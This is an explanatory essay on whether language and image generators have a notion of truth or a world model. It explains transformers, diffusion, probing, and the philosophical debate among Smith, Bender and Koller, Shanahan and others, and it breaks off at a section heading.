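# Truth, Fiction and World Models in Deep Learning Systems

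## How generative models work, and three meanings of a notion of truth

Generative models are computer systems that produce new text, images or video resembling their training data. The chatbot ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney and the video generator Veo all run on such models. Their output is often accurate but sometimes invented, and the two can look alike. Some critics say this is because nothing inside such a system compares what is real with what somebody merely wrote or drew, and they conclude that it has no model of the world. Other researchers have looked inside these systems and report structures that seem to track truth, or the state of a game board. People often confuse two questions in this dispute, whether a system has a notion of truth and whether it has a model of the world, and the answers to both depend on how the system works.

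### From text to the next token

All these systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network's output scores well on some measure.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It takes a text x and computes, for every token τ in the vocabulary, a probability that τ comes next. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) write this probability as P(τ | x) in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*. In an invented example, a model given "Edinburgh is in" might assign 0.6 to "Scotland", 0.1 to "the" and 0.0002 to "Wales". The software around the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the whole computation again, so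 a long answer takes many rounds.

Nearly all language models use a design called the transformer, described in Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). Each token starts as a list of numbers that doesn't depend on the surrounding text. Each layer then mixes in information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones, in a step called attention. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" come to reflect the class. After the last layer, the network converts the numbers for the last token into probabilities for the next one.

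Developers train such a model in two phases. In the first, pretraining, they run an enormous body of text through the network. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, reports about 22 trillion tokens of training text for some of them. At each position the network predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that followed. The penalty for a bad prediction is −log P(actual next token), and it is calculated the same way whether the text is an atlas, a novel or a lie. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions.

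Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes rewards based on human feedback from verifiable rewards, which suit tasks such as mathematics and programming. The difference matters for truth because human raters sometimes approve of falsehoods and reward them, whereas a program that checks a sum rewards only the correct answer. Many current models also learn in this phase to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The finished product includes more than the model. ChatGPT, for example, combines its models with web access and other software.

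### From noise to a picture

Most image generators use a different procedure, called diffusion. Developers add random noise to training pictures and train a network to remove it. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) divides the method into a forward process, which adds noise until no trace of the picture remains, and a learned reverse process, which removes the noise gradually.

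The arithmetic is simplest in a recent variant called flow matching. *NanoFLUX* (2026), which describes an image generator small enough for a phone, sets it out. Take a picture x₀ and a field of pure noise ε, and blend them:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

At t = 0 the blend is the clean picture, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of t and the picture's caption, and learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. To make a new picture, the system starts at t = 1 with random noise and the user's caption, computes the direction, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats until t reaches 0. In practice the calculation runs on a compressed version of the image, which another network expands into pixels at the end.

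The network uses the caption at every step. Many systems strengthen the caption's influence by computing the direction once with it and once without it, then amplifying the difference. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) calls such methods guidance. The same steps run in the same order whether a user asks for Edinburgh Castle or for Hogwarts, the fictional castle in the Harry Potter novels. Only an experiment could show whether the network still processes the two castles differently.

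### Reading and changing what is inside

While a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. In a transformer, these numbers accumulate in a running total called the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as the initial numbers for each token plus everything the layers have added so far. The stream contains information that is missing from the output. For example, according to *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers have recovered correct answers from it in cases where the model's output was a hallucination, a false or invented statement presented as fact.

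The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a simple classifier trained on them. A researcher collects, say, a thousand sentences labeled "true" or "false", runs each through the model, records the activations h at some layer, and trains the probe to predict the label from h. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum, w·h + b, and outputs "true" when the sum is above zero. The weights w define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the activations carry information about truth, or about something that correlated with truth in that collection of sentences.

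A successful probe shows only that the labels can be predicted from the model's activations. Barez and colleagues point out that an activation can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Mud on a car's tyres likewise carries information about where the car has been, but it doesn't steer the car. The probe may also have learned something that merely correlates with truth, such as familiarity, if the true sentences in the collection happen to be more familiar than the false ones. And a sufficiently flexible classifier can work out the answer itself from partial information in the data, so its success reflects its own capacity more than the model's. One safeguard is a control task, which means training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does almost as well on those, its success on the real labels means little.

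To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers change the activations and watch the output. They can delete the component of h along w, which leaves h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w. They can also copy that component from one sentence into the processing of another, or add a multiple of w, which is called steering. Millière and Buckner give the example of probes that can read from a model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. When researchers erased that information, the model became worse at choosing between "is" and "are", so it had relied on what the probe found. An equivalent test for truth would push the activations for a false sentence towards the "true" side and check whether the model, when asked, now endorses the sentence.

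Interventions can also mislead. If deleting information from one part of the network doesn't change the output, that does not prove the network wasn't using the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. When pushing the network's activations along a direction does change the output, the change may come from a side effect, since one direction can affect several features. Still, an intervention with the predicted result is much better evidence than any probe score that the network uses the information.

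### Four sentences

Four short sentences help to keep the issues apart:

- Edinburgh is in Scotland.
- Edinburgh is in Wales.
- Hogwarts is in Scotland.
- The Ondari River is in Scotland.

Edinburgh is in Scotland, not Wales. Hogwarts is in Scotland only in a story. The Ondari River does not exist and appears in no well-known story. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) uses the name as an example of an invented entity. Some people would call the sentence "The Ondari River is in Scotland" false, since Scotland has no such river, and others would say that it is neither true nor false.

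Researchers have built large sets of sentences on this pattern. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use true sentences ("The city of Surat is located in India"), false ones, fictional ones ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and ones about invented places, such as the city of Norminsk in the country of Jamoates. They class fictional sentences as neither true nor false, even when the sentences are true in the story, because they want to measure truth about the real world. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes using a program to generate names for invented places from the letter patterns of real ones, then checking the names against a geographical database and with a web search, so that there is no fact about these places for the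 model to recover.

A language model may well give "Scotland" a high probability after both "Edinburgh is in" and "Hogwarts is in", because the word often follows such phrases in the training text. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, made the point with other examples. "Neil Armstrong" is the likely continuation of a sentence about the first person on the Moon, "the Shire" of one about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, and "little star" of "Twinkle twinkle". A reader would see a fact about the world, a fact about a novel and a line of verse, but all three are just likely continuations of the text.

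Dies and colleagues measured such probabilities in 21 language models. On average, true sentences were the most probable, followed by false sentences about real things, fictional sentences that are true in their stories, fictional sentences in general, and the invented ones. False claims about real cities therefore ranked above correct claims about imaginary ones. This is roughly the order one would expect from a measure of familiarity. It holds only on average, so a model may well continue a sentence about a famous school in a best-selling novel more confidently than one about a real hamlet in the Highlands.

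Token probabilities are hard to interpret even for plain facts. When a model completes "Edinburgh is in", any probability it gives to "the" lowers the probability of "Scotland". This need not reflect doubt about where Edinburgh is, since "Edinburgh is in the east of Scotland" is also true. The model assigns probability to a string of characters, not to the claim that the string expresses. Millière and Buckner cite Keeling and Street's argument that this difference makes it unsafe to infer a model's degree of belief from its token probabilities.

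Next-token probabilities can still contain information about what is real, depending on the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger give a model the text "Is e real or fictional? It is", with a name in place of e, and compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. A model could give "Scotland" a high probability after both Edinburgh and Hogwarts and still separate the two names on this test.

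### Three things a notion of truth can mean

When someone says that a model has, or lacks, a notion of truth, they may mean any of three things.

The most modest meaning is a truth signal, an internal state that differs reliably between true statements, such as "Edinburgh is in Scotland", and false ones, such as "Edinburgh is in Wales". Researchers test for it with probes and interventions. A probe trained on statements about cities should still work on statements about medicines, and on negated sentences such as "Edinburgh is not in Wales", which change the truth value but keep most of the words. Shifting the signal should change what the model asserts. A truth signal need not handle the Hogwarts sentence sensibly. A probe with only two possible answers must label it true or false, so Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train theirs with a third answer, "neither", for statements where the model's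 training supports neither the claim nor its denial.

A model might also, or instead, mark reality status, meaning whether it represents something as real, fictional or merely supposed. This marking would separate Edinburgh from Hogwarts. The real-or-fictional question is a fairly easy test because it brings up the distinction itself. It would be stronger evidence if the marking affected answers to questions that do not mention the distinction, such as a request for train times to Hogwarts. The invented Ondari River serves as a control, because fictional places are generally less familiar to a model than real ones. An internal state that responds in the same way to Hogwarts and the Ondari River might reflect only that a name is rare. "In the novels, Hogwarts is in Scotland" is true of real books, so a model that marks reality status well should treat it differently from "Hogwarts is in Scotland".

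The most demanding meaning is a concept of truth, which is a grasp that a representation can be wrong and that whether it is wrong depends on the world. Having internal states that can be wrong is not enough. In an example from philosophy that Millière and Buckner use, flies trigger a neural state in a frog, and occasionally a bee does too. If the state's function is to detect flies, the bee causes an error, but the frog can make that error without any idea of what an error is. To credit a system with the concept, we would want it to treat its own statements as open to correction, distinguish "everyone writes this" from "this is so", and change its answer when it meets good evidence but not when a user merely insists. Shanahan also requires that the system be able to use the words "true" and "false" in all the ways people do, including when looking for oneself, consulting a reference work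 and arguing with others. By that standard, we would have to examine the whole system, including any tools and sensors, and probing the bare model could not settle the matter. How much of this behaviour a concept of truth requires is a philosophical question, so people who agree on every observation may still disagree about whether a system has the concept.

Whether a system has a world model is a separate question from whether it has a notion of truth. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea of a world model back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and try out actions on it. Millière and Buckner offer a minimal definition, on which a world model is an internal structure that mirrors the relations among things in some domain and that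 the system depends on for its success. Some definitions are stricter, and researchers disagree about which to use. A world model might represent, for instance, that Edinburgh lies north of Cardiff and that the two are connected by rail. A system could have all of that without any internal mark identifying the layout as real, and it could have an equally detailed plan of the corridors of Hogwarts. Conversely, a long list of unconnected sentences, each correctly labelled "true" or "false", would contain a truth signal but no world model. Evidence for a world model is therefore not yet evidence for a notion of truth, and a system that confidently states falsehoods may still have an accurate world model.

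## The argument that these systems have nothing to compare their outputs with

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made the sceptical case in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), three years before ChatGPT appeared. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes a passage in which he expected computing and AI to be about as consequential as the Scientific Revolution. He also predicted that deep learning would not lead to genuine intelligence, because he thought these systems work on representations of the world without treating those representations as answerable to it. This objection had little to do with how well the systems performed.

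### Reckoning and judgment

Smith used the word "reckoning" for what computers do, which is to manipulate representations, whether symbols in a logic program or patterns of numbers in a neural network. Reckoning can be extraordinarily effective. He thought people at their best have judgment, which he defined in his 2019 talk *Reckoning and Judgment* as "dispassionate, deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

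This is partly a description of wisdom, and only part of it bears on truth. In *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published in Scientific American the same year, Smith wrote that a system with judgment must "distinguish appearance from reality—and defer to reality as the authority". By deference he means that when a representation doesn't match the world, the system must treat the representation as wrong.

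In his example, he seems to see the coffee cup on his desk jump two inches into the air. He would not believe it. He would suspect that he had blinked, that someone had jostled the desk, or that an earthquake had started. "I would take that apparent impossibility as evidence of a misunderstanding or mistake", he wrote, and he would look for the mistake in his own picture of events. On his account, a reckoning system has no such standpoint and processes the levitating cup like any other input.

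Smith also required that a system take objects to be objects. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) reproduces the passage that best explains this requirement. You tell a computer to copy a file to the USB stick in slot A, but just before it does so, someone swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick. A person might make the same mistake, but they would have had a particular stick in mind, and on hearing of the swap would realise that the file had gone to the wrong one. Smith's objection is that the computer cannot distinguish the particular stick from the description "what is in the drive".

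A mind has to work out even how the world divides into objects, and it may get this wrong. The London Review of Books' *insanely complicated hopelessly inadequate* retells Smith's comparison of a map of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario, with an aerial photograph that also shows the ground under the water. Every island has a crisp outline on the map, but in the photograph it is hard to say where an island ends or how many there are. Judgment therefore includes a readiness to revise that division, and Smith concluded that "it is not enough simply to have a world model". Mitchell, who shares much of his outlook, describes the engagement with the world that AI lacks as "having a world model". Smith's essay distinguishes such engagement from having a model, because a system could have a detailed model and never check it against the world.

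### An octopus and a sealed-off model

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU stands for natural language understanding). They imagine two English speakers, alone on separate islands, who talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never been on land, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict how each person will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them itself. It handles small talk well, and when the islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can reply with praise because similar messages usually got praise. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected "bear" or "stick"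 with anything except other words.

According to Millière and Buckner's summary, Bender and Koller conclude that a language model cannot learn meaning because its training doesn't connect words to the things they stand for. An older version of this worry is that someone who knows no Hungarian could not learn it from a Hungarian dictionary, because each definition only uses more Hungarian words.

One part of the octopus story is a prediction that the impostor will fail once something unfamiliar comes up. This has not held up well for language models. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks, on which people have written far more than two islanders could. The story also illustrates a principle that doesn't depend on the prediction. On this view, the octopus would still only be relating words to words, however much it had read about bears.

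Shanahan argued about truth and took no position on meaning. Suppose Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies to the south of Rwanda, and then asks a chatbot. Both answer "Burundi". Bob could check his answer by looking it up, asking someone who knows, arguing it out with Alice or travelling there. The bare language model, without the software around it, can do none of this. It "has no access to any external reality against which its words might be measured", and it cannot rely on agreement with other speakers either. Shanahan allowed that the model contains knowledge in the sense in which an encyclopedia does, but we don't credit an encyclopedia with beliefs. He went further and wrote that no mechanism inside the model could, by itself, respond to whether the predicted text is true. This further claim needs separate support because it is about the model's internal workings rather than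 its access to the world.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects some readers' interpretation of him as saying that language models are mere next-token predictors and could never have beliefs. He asks whether a word such as "belief" suits a given system. He thinks the word belongs first to situations like one where someone asks whether a pot is full of water, and another person walks over, looks in and reports back. A simple chatbot can't look in the pot. A system with a camera, a search engine or a robot body comes closer, and with each addition he sees less need for caution about the word.

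### Indifference to truth

Other critics focus on what the systems are for. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, borrow the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what is true and, in the passage that Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, deceives us mainly about what he is up to. Hicks and colleagues call this deceptive kind hard bullshit. Soft bullshit needs no deception, and Humphries, in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, defines it as "an utterance produced without regard for the truth". Hicks and colleagues argue that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because the program cannot be concerned with truth and its makers designed it to write text that "looks truth-apt".

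On this definition, a chatbot's answers would be bullshit if truth played no part in how it produced them, even if 99 out of 100 were correct. A good score on a test of facts therefore does not directly refute the charge.

Other sceptics think the label is too generous. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, holds that AI systems can neither lie nor carelessly talk nonsense, because even carelessness requires motivation and a model of other minds. *Language Without Propositions* (2026) makes a similar point more carefully. It argues that a language model has no concept of truth, so it cannot understand the norm of truth and ignore it, as a human bullshitter does.

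*Language Without Propositions* also separates two problems that critics often treat as one. The truth source problem is that nobody supplies the model with true statements reliably marked as true. Its training text includes outdated science and popular myths, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. The paper reports that this claim appears more often than its correction in large collections of text. Users also make mistakes, and the web pages that a search retrieves contain errors. The truth representation problem is that the model, according to the paper, has only tokens and their relations, with no internal unit corresponding to a proposition, the kind of thing that can be true or false.

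Either problem could exist without the other. A model trained only on truths, including "Cardiff is in Wales" and "Perth is in Scotland", might still blend familiar patterns and output "Swansea is in Scotland". Conversely, a model that represented propositions perfectly would be useless as a guide to geography if it were trained only on falsehoods. The paper attributes confabulation, in which a model produces a confident statement that appears nowhere in its training text, to the representation problem. It proposes building elementary propositions into the network's starting vectors.

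### Photographs of events that nobody photographed

Image generators seem to fit the argument even better. A generator runs the same noise-removing procedure, steered by the caption, whether a user requests a photograph of the Battle of Hastings or an oil painting of it. The word "photograph" pushes the result towards sharp focus and film grain, and "oil painting" pushes it towards brushstrokes. There were no cameras in 1066, but the procedure runs just as it would for a battle that was photographed.

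For people, a photograph differs from a painting in how it was made as well as how it looks. Light from the scene forms the photograph, so its contents depend on what was in front of the camera, whereas a painter can add a horse that nobody saw. The generator's "photograph" has no such link to the battle, because it depends on the network's weights, the caption and the noise. Many of the training pictures show real scenes, but others show film sets, and a still from a costume drama can look exactly like a record of an event. The truth source problem therefore arises for captions as it does for sentences.

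A picture by itself, however, is neither true nor false. A generated image of a flooded street is harmless as an illustration and becomes false only when someone presents it as news. The complaint that image generators have no internal way to mark a picture as a record or an invention is therefore more about reality status than about truth.

### The steps of the argument

Put together, the sceptical case runs roughly as follows:

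1. A system has a notion of truth only if it treats its representations as answerable to the world, so that the world wins when the two disagree.
2. A generative model meets the world only through representations that people have made, such as texts, pictures and captions.
3. Training rewards the model for output that resembles those representations, whether or not they are accurate.
4. So nothing inside the model compares what is represented with what is real.
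5. So the model has no notion of truth.
6. A system with no notion of truth has no model of the world.

None of these critics sets out the argument in this form, and several would reject at least one of its six lines. The last line holds only on some definitions of a world model. *Language Without Propositions* treats an adequate model of the world as a model of all the true propositions, which a system that cannot represent truth could not have. But a satellite navigation unit has a world model in the minimal sense, because it contains a map of the roads and uses it to plan routes, and it has no notion of truth. Smith's remark that a world model is not enough for judgment also implies that a system could have a world model without judgment.

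The lines about truth are harder to dismiss because they combine four complaints, and a reply to one often doesn't answer the others. The complaints are that the system has no access to the world (line 2), doesn't aim at truth (line 3), makes no internal comparison (line 4), and lacks the concern for the world that line 1 requires on Smith's strict reading.

### Access to the world

One reply is that speakers can refer to things they have never encountered. Most people who talk about Shakespeare know little about him, and some of what they believe is wrong, but they are still talking about Shakespeare. In the account of reference that philosophers have developed since the 1970s, they can do this because a chain of speakers connects them to him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, extend this idea to language models. People connected to Shakespeare by such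 a chain wrote the training text, so a model's "Shakespeare" may refer to him too.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop a version on which a model resembles a library full of copies. A photocopy of a letter is about whatever the letter was about, even if nobody supervises the copying. They test the idea on very simple text generators. A generator that always bases its output on a very long stretch of preceding text copies passages from its training data, so its output inherits the meaning of the originals. If a generator instead draws single words at random, the word "Shakespeare" in its output can still refer to Shakespeare, but a whole phrase inherits no meaning as a phrase, because nothing in the data joined those words together.

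Millière and Buckner note that in Saul Kripke's original account, a speaker has to intend to use a name as others used it, and it is unclear whether a model can intend anything. Some defenders answer that a model's design can replace this intention because it reproduces past usage, while others drop the requirement. Lederman and Mahowald raise a harder case, which they call the novel reference problem. Models appear to make up names for things they have just created, such as part of a picture drawn in keyboard characters, and no chain of earlier speakers connects those names to those things. Lederman and Mahowald suggest crediting models with intentions if that best explains their behaviour, which gives up much of the view that a model is like a library.

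If the reply succeeds, a chatbot's sentence "Edinburgh is in Wales" is about Edinburgh, and false. This matters because a string of marks about nothing couldn't be false. But it gives the model no means of noticing the error. The history of the word "Edinburgh" leads back to a city and that of "Hogwarts" to a novelist's imagination, but Mandelkern and Linzen say that reference may hold "even if the LMs have no way to grasp or access those histories". A sceptic can accept all of that and keep the rest of the argument. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) describes the remaining problem, which is that models are open to the world's truths only through the people who provide text and feedback, and those people can distort them. Still, a historian of ancient Rome also depends mostly on other people's texts, and we would not say that the historian has no access to Rome.

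The other reply is that many current systems can search the web, run programs and take in images. Running a program is the clearest case of feedback from outside, because whether the code crashes does not depend on what anybody has written about it. Searching gives weaker feedback because it mostly returns more human text, although Bob would probably settle the question about Burundi the same way. Images help less than one might expect. Shanahan pointed out in 2022 that a model which calls a picture "a dog" may be responding to the kennel, because training teaches it which words go with which pictures without ensuring that the dog itself prompts the word. He thought it would be less troubling to say that a system had beliefs if it made guesses about an image, checked them and retrained itself on its mistakes.

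The argument that these systems have nothing to compare their outputs with applies to a bare network but not to many of the products built on one. It also applies to an image generator that works only from a caption and noise, since no step in its procedure checks the image against the event. A chatbot with tools has search results and error messages to compare its answers with, but experiments are needed to find out whether it changes an answer when they contradict it.

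### An aim at truth

The complaint about aims relies heavily on next-token prediction. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that language models only predict tokens, and so cannot have more sophisticated abilities, because pretraining teaches them to predict tokens. They argue that this inference ignores post-training, which optimises the model for other things, and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

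Post-training is directly relevant to whether the system aims at truth. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Mollo and Millière that starts from the common philosophical view that an internal state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and gets that function from a history of selection. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because they were selected for doing so. Next-token prediction alone does not seem to select for tracking the world. But when developers reward factually accurate answers, they favour internal states that contribute to accuracy, and those states may acquire the function of representing how things are. On this argument, cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of representation. This conflicts with Shanahan's view that they are what bring a system closer to belief.

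How far this goes depends on what the rewards measure. Shanahan imagines a divisive politician, Boris Frump. A base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with a compliment or an obscenity. After training on human feedback, it produces "a well-known politician". The model now predicts which likely words "that users and raters would most approve of" come next, and nobody has checked any facts about Frump. Approval matches truth only where raters know the facts. Automatic checks avoid this problem in mathematics and code, but they don't cover facts such as the location of Edinburgh.

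Defenders of the bullshit argument could answer that all these aims belong to the developers, and that the program itself still isn't concerned with anything. That answer relies on an ambiguity in "indifferent to the truth". A smoke alarm doesn't care about fires, but smoke still affects whether it goes off. If "indifferent" means that truth makes no difference to the output, the charge is false of any model successfully trained towards accuracy, at least on the subjects where the training worked. If it means that the model doesn't care, the charge may well be true, but then it is Smith's complaint about concern, and how the model was trained adds no support to it. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, a reply to Hicks and colleagues, likewise questions whether Frankfurt's category, which is partly moral, applies to a language model at all.

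### Comparison inside the model

The critics mostly infer line 4, the claim that nothing in the model compares what is represented with what is real, from the way the model learns. The second mistake in the redescription fallacy matters most here. Given the text "37 × 43 =", a network could lower its penalty by memorising "1591", but a network that had learned to multiply would also do well on problems it had never seen. Training on the next token can produce a procedure for multiplication even though multiplication is not part of the objective. In the same way, if tracking which claims are accurate helps to predict text, training could produce an internal state that tracks this. It is not obvious that it helps, since the training text comes from many writers who believe different things, some of whom are lying. But a model's isolation from the world does not rule out such a state, just as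 a prisoner who has never left a cell could work out from a good library which of its books were unreliable.

Shanahan's statement that a model's mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth is therefore stronger than his argument supports. Rehak makes the same jump from the statistical procedure to the conclusion that meaning "technically cannot matter to the system". *Language Without Propositions* starts from the fact that the model takes in tokens, but a network's input does not determine what its later layers represent. For example, a camera takes in light one pixel at a time, and software can still find faces in the picture.

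The paper also argues that these systems hallucinate too often to have propositions inside them. This is some evidence, but it is equally consistent with the model holding the right answer and failing to use it. Researchers have recovered correct answers from models' activations, which supports this possibility. A false statement shows that whatever the model represented did not control what it wrote, but it doesn't show that the model represented nothing.

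*Language Without Propositions* describes a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues, sometimes cited in this debate, that every language model must hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. The proof uses diagonalization. All possible language models are put in a list, and at each input in turn the correct answer is defined to differ from the one that a chosen model gives. If every model on the list is chosen infinitely often, every model is wrong infinitely often. The result is sound, but the "truth" in it is a function defined so that the models get it wrong, and the paper doubts that this explains everyday errors. The proof also doesn't show that a model has no internal signal separating "Edinburgh is in Scotland" from "Edinburgh is in Wales".

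None of this proves that such a signal exists, but it makes line 4 a hypothesis rather than a conclusion, and researchers can test it by reading and changing activations. The hypothesis has two parts, because a model might carry a truth signal without ever checking a draft answer against what it has stored and revising the draft. Any such check would compare one representation with another, not with the world directly, though much the same is true of brains.

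### Concern for the world

These replies leave Smith's own complaint mostly unanswered. He wrote, in a line that Mitchell quotes, that to tell appearance from reality a system "must care about the difference", and his verdict on the systems people actually build was "They don't give a damn". More access doesn't answer this complaint, since the computer in his example had a direct electrical connection to the USB stick. Training for accuracy doesn't answer it either, just as a better sensor wouldn't make a smoke alarm care about fires.

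The complaint persists partly because it is hard to test. Keer, a sympathetic reader, admits being unable to tell when Smith is sketching a definite mechanism and when he is leaving room for a theory nobody has yet. The standard is also very high. People often fail to defer to reality, and some go for years without checking a belief that a minute's search would overturn. Smith could reply that judgment is an ideal people can at least recognise, even when they fall short of it, but that makes the standard less useful for deciding whether a particular machine has any judgment.

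Some of what he asked for shows up in behaviour, and researchers can test whether a system gives way to good evidence but not to mere insistence. They could also give an AI agent that writes software a version of the USB test, by replacing a file it has just written with another of the same name and seeing whether it distinguishes its own file from the replacement. A system that passed such tests across many settings would show deference in practice, and only whether it cared would remain in doubt. Mitchell's personal view is that current chatbots also fail to care, because they have no self for which anything is at stake. No existing probe or behavioural test would settle whether they care.

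A sceptic who falls back on the claim that nothing matters to a language model can conclude only that the model may lack a concept of truth in the most demanding sense. It could still have a truth signal, which doesn't require caring about anything. The philosopher Donald Davidson would have disagreed with part of this, because he held that nothing can have beliefs without grasping that they might be mistaken. But even on his view, a system without beliefs could contain an accurate map of Scotland and use it to find the way to Edinburgh.

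## What learning to predict requires: a model of the world or of its many writers

The usual reason for expecting a language model to form a map of Scotland without being given one is that a system that predicts text very well has probably modelled the process that produced it. People who accept this disagree about what that process is. Some say it is largely the world itself (the one-world view), since most authors who write that Edinburgh is in Scotland do so because it is. Others say it is many authors, some honest, some mistaken and some making things up (the many-writers view). On this second view, a model that learns to predict all of them learns many accounts of the world, and its training does not favour the true one.

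### Modelling the world in order to predict words

The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, defend the one-world view with the example of a physics textbook. A network would predict the textbook's sentences better if it had some internal model of physics. Representing the world can therefore help a network predict words, even though pretraining never directly rewards such representations.

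In Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, Levinstein describes world models as "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work" and thinks they operate alongside shallower rules of thumb. On this account, a language model could have a decent model of how tides work but only word associations about tax law.

Goldstein and Levinstein also use the idea of hypotheses to reply to Bender and Koller's thought experiment about an octopus that knows only the messages it intercepts on a telegraph cable. Scientists infer microscopic causes from patterns they can observe, and Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a sufficiently capable octopus could likewise infer what sort of world would produce the messages. They admit that there is little direct evidence that language models form explicit hypotheses, but they cite an experiment by Shai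 and colleagues that shows something close to this in small networks.

An imaginary machine has two states, "wet" and "dry", and occasionally switches between them. It prints "umbrella" mostly when wet and "ice cream" mostly when dry. An observer who sees only the words can't be sure of the state, but the best way to predict the next word is to estimate how likely each state is, say 80% wet, and update the estimate after each word. Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the output of more complicated machines of this kind. They found such estimates in the residual stream, arranged in the geometric pattern that probability theory predicts, even where the pattern was a fractal. The networks also carried information about words beyond the next one.

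So predicting words can produce a model of something that never appears in the words. But in the experiment, a single machine with fixed rules generated all the data. A chatbot's training text is more like the output of millions of machines, many of which have their own rules for when to print "umbrella".

### How an internal state comes to be about something

A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that the network's internal states represent anything. Goldstein and Levinstein answer with conditions drawn from the main philosophical theories of representation. To represent a thing, an internal state should carry information about it, as smoke does about fire. The state should also affect what the system does and play a part in something like ordinary reasoning. The relations among such states should mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror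 distances on the ground. Finally, some selection process should have favoured the state because of what it tracks.

They argue that language models meet all five conditions to a fair degree. For the fourth, they cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 (a language model from 2020) small grids of characters and a few examples of how to name directions on them. The examples covered only northerly and easterly directions, but GPT-3 could also name southerly and westerly ones, so its stored relations among the four words matched those among the directions.

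Goldstein and Levinstein also report failures, such as models that have learned "A is B" but often fail to answer correctly when asked about B. They suggest that in such cases the representations exist but are complicated and depend heavily on context. They hold that the conditions can be met more or less fully, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet them to a small degree. They leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires, which also require stable dispositions to act.

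In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) rely mainly on selection. They argue, as Millière and Buckner report, that a history of selection gives an internal state the function of tracking something. Having that function also makes it possible for the state to be wrong. For example, evolution favoured cells in the visual cortex for detecting edges, so they misrepresent when they fire with no edge present. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it, because it has no such function.

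The selection they have in mind for language models is post-training for accuracy. Human workers rank several answers to the same question by criteria such as truthfulness, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and the developers then train the language model to score well with that network. The model's internal states can acquire the function of tracking the world even if the model doesn't become very accurate. Similarly, prey animals' alarm states represent predators even though the animals often react to predators that aren't there.

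Relying on human workers to reward true answers is a weak point, because the true answer and the answer that the workers believe are usually the same. The internal state that earns the reward could therefore have the function of tracking either one. Philosophers discuss a similar problem about toads, which snap at flies but also at other small, dark, moving things, so it's unclear whether a toad's brain represents flies or small, dark, moving things in general. The difference hardly matters when the workers' belief is true, as with "Edinburgh is in Scotland". But if most of the workers falsely believe that people use only 10% of their brains, post-training will favour a state that tracks their belief.

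In their 2026 summary of the argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière add, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in tightly constrained domains such as the legal moves of a board game. A reader of the summary objected that engineers also tune the controller in a simple feedback device such as a thermostat until its internal states guide successful behaviour. The comparison is fair, but it damages the argument only if representing something requires a mind, and Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that it does. They also don't claim that language models have "any conception of truth or falsity". If they are right, a model's internal states can be about Edinburgh and can misrepresent it, but the sceptics demand more than that. They want a system that treats its own representations as correct or incorrect depending on how the world is.

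### When simplicity favours the real variables

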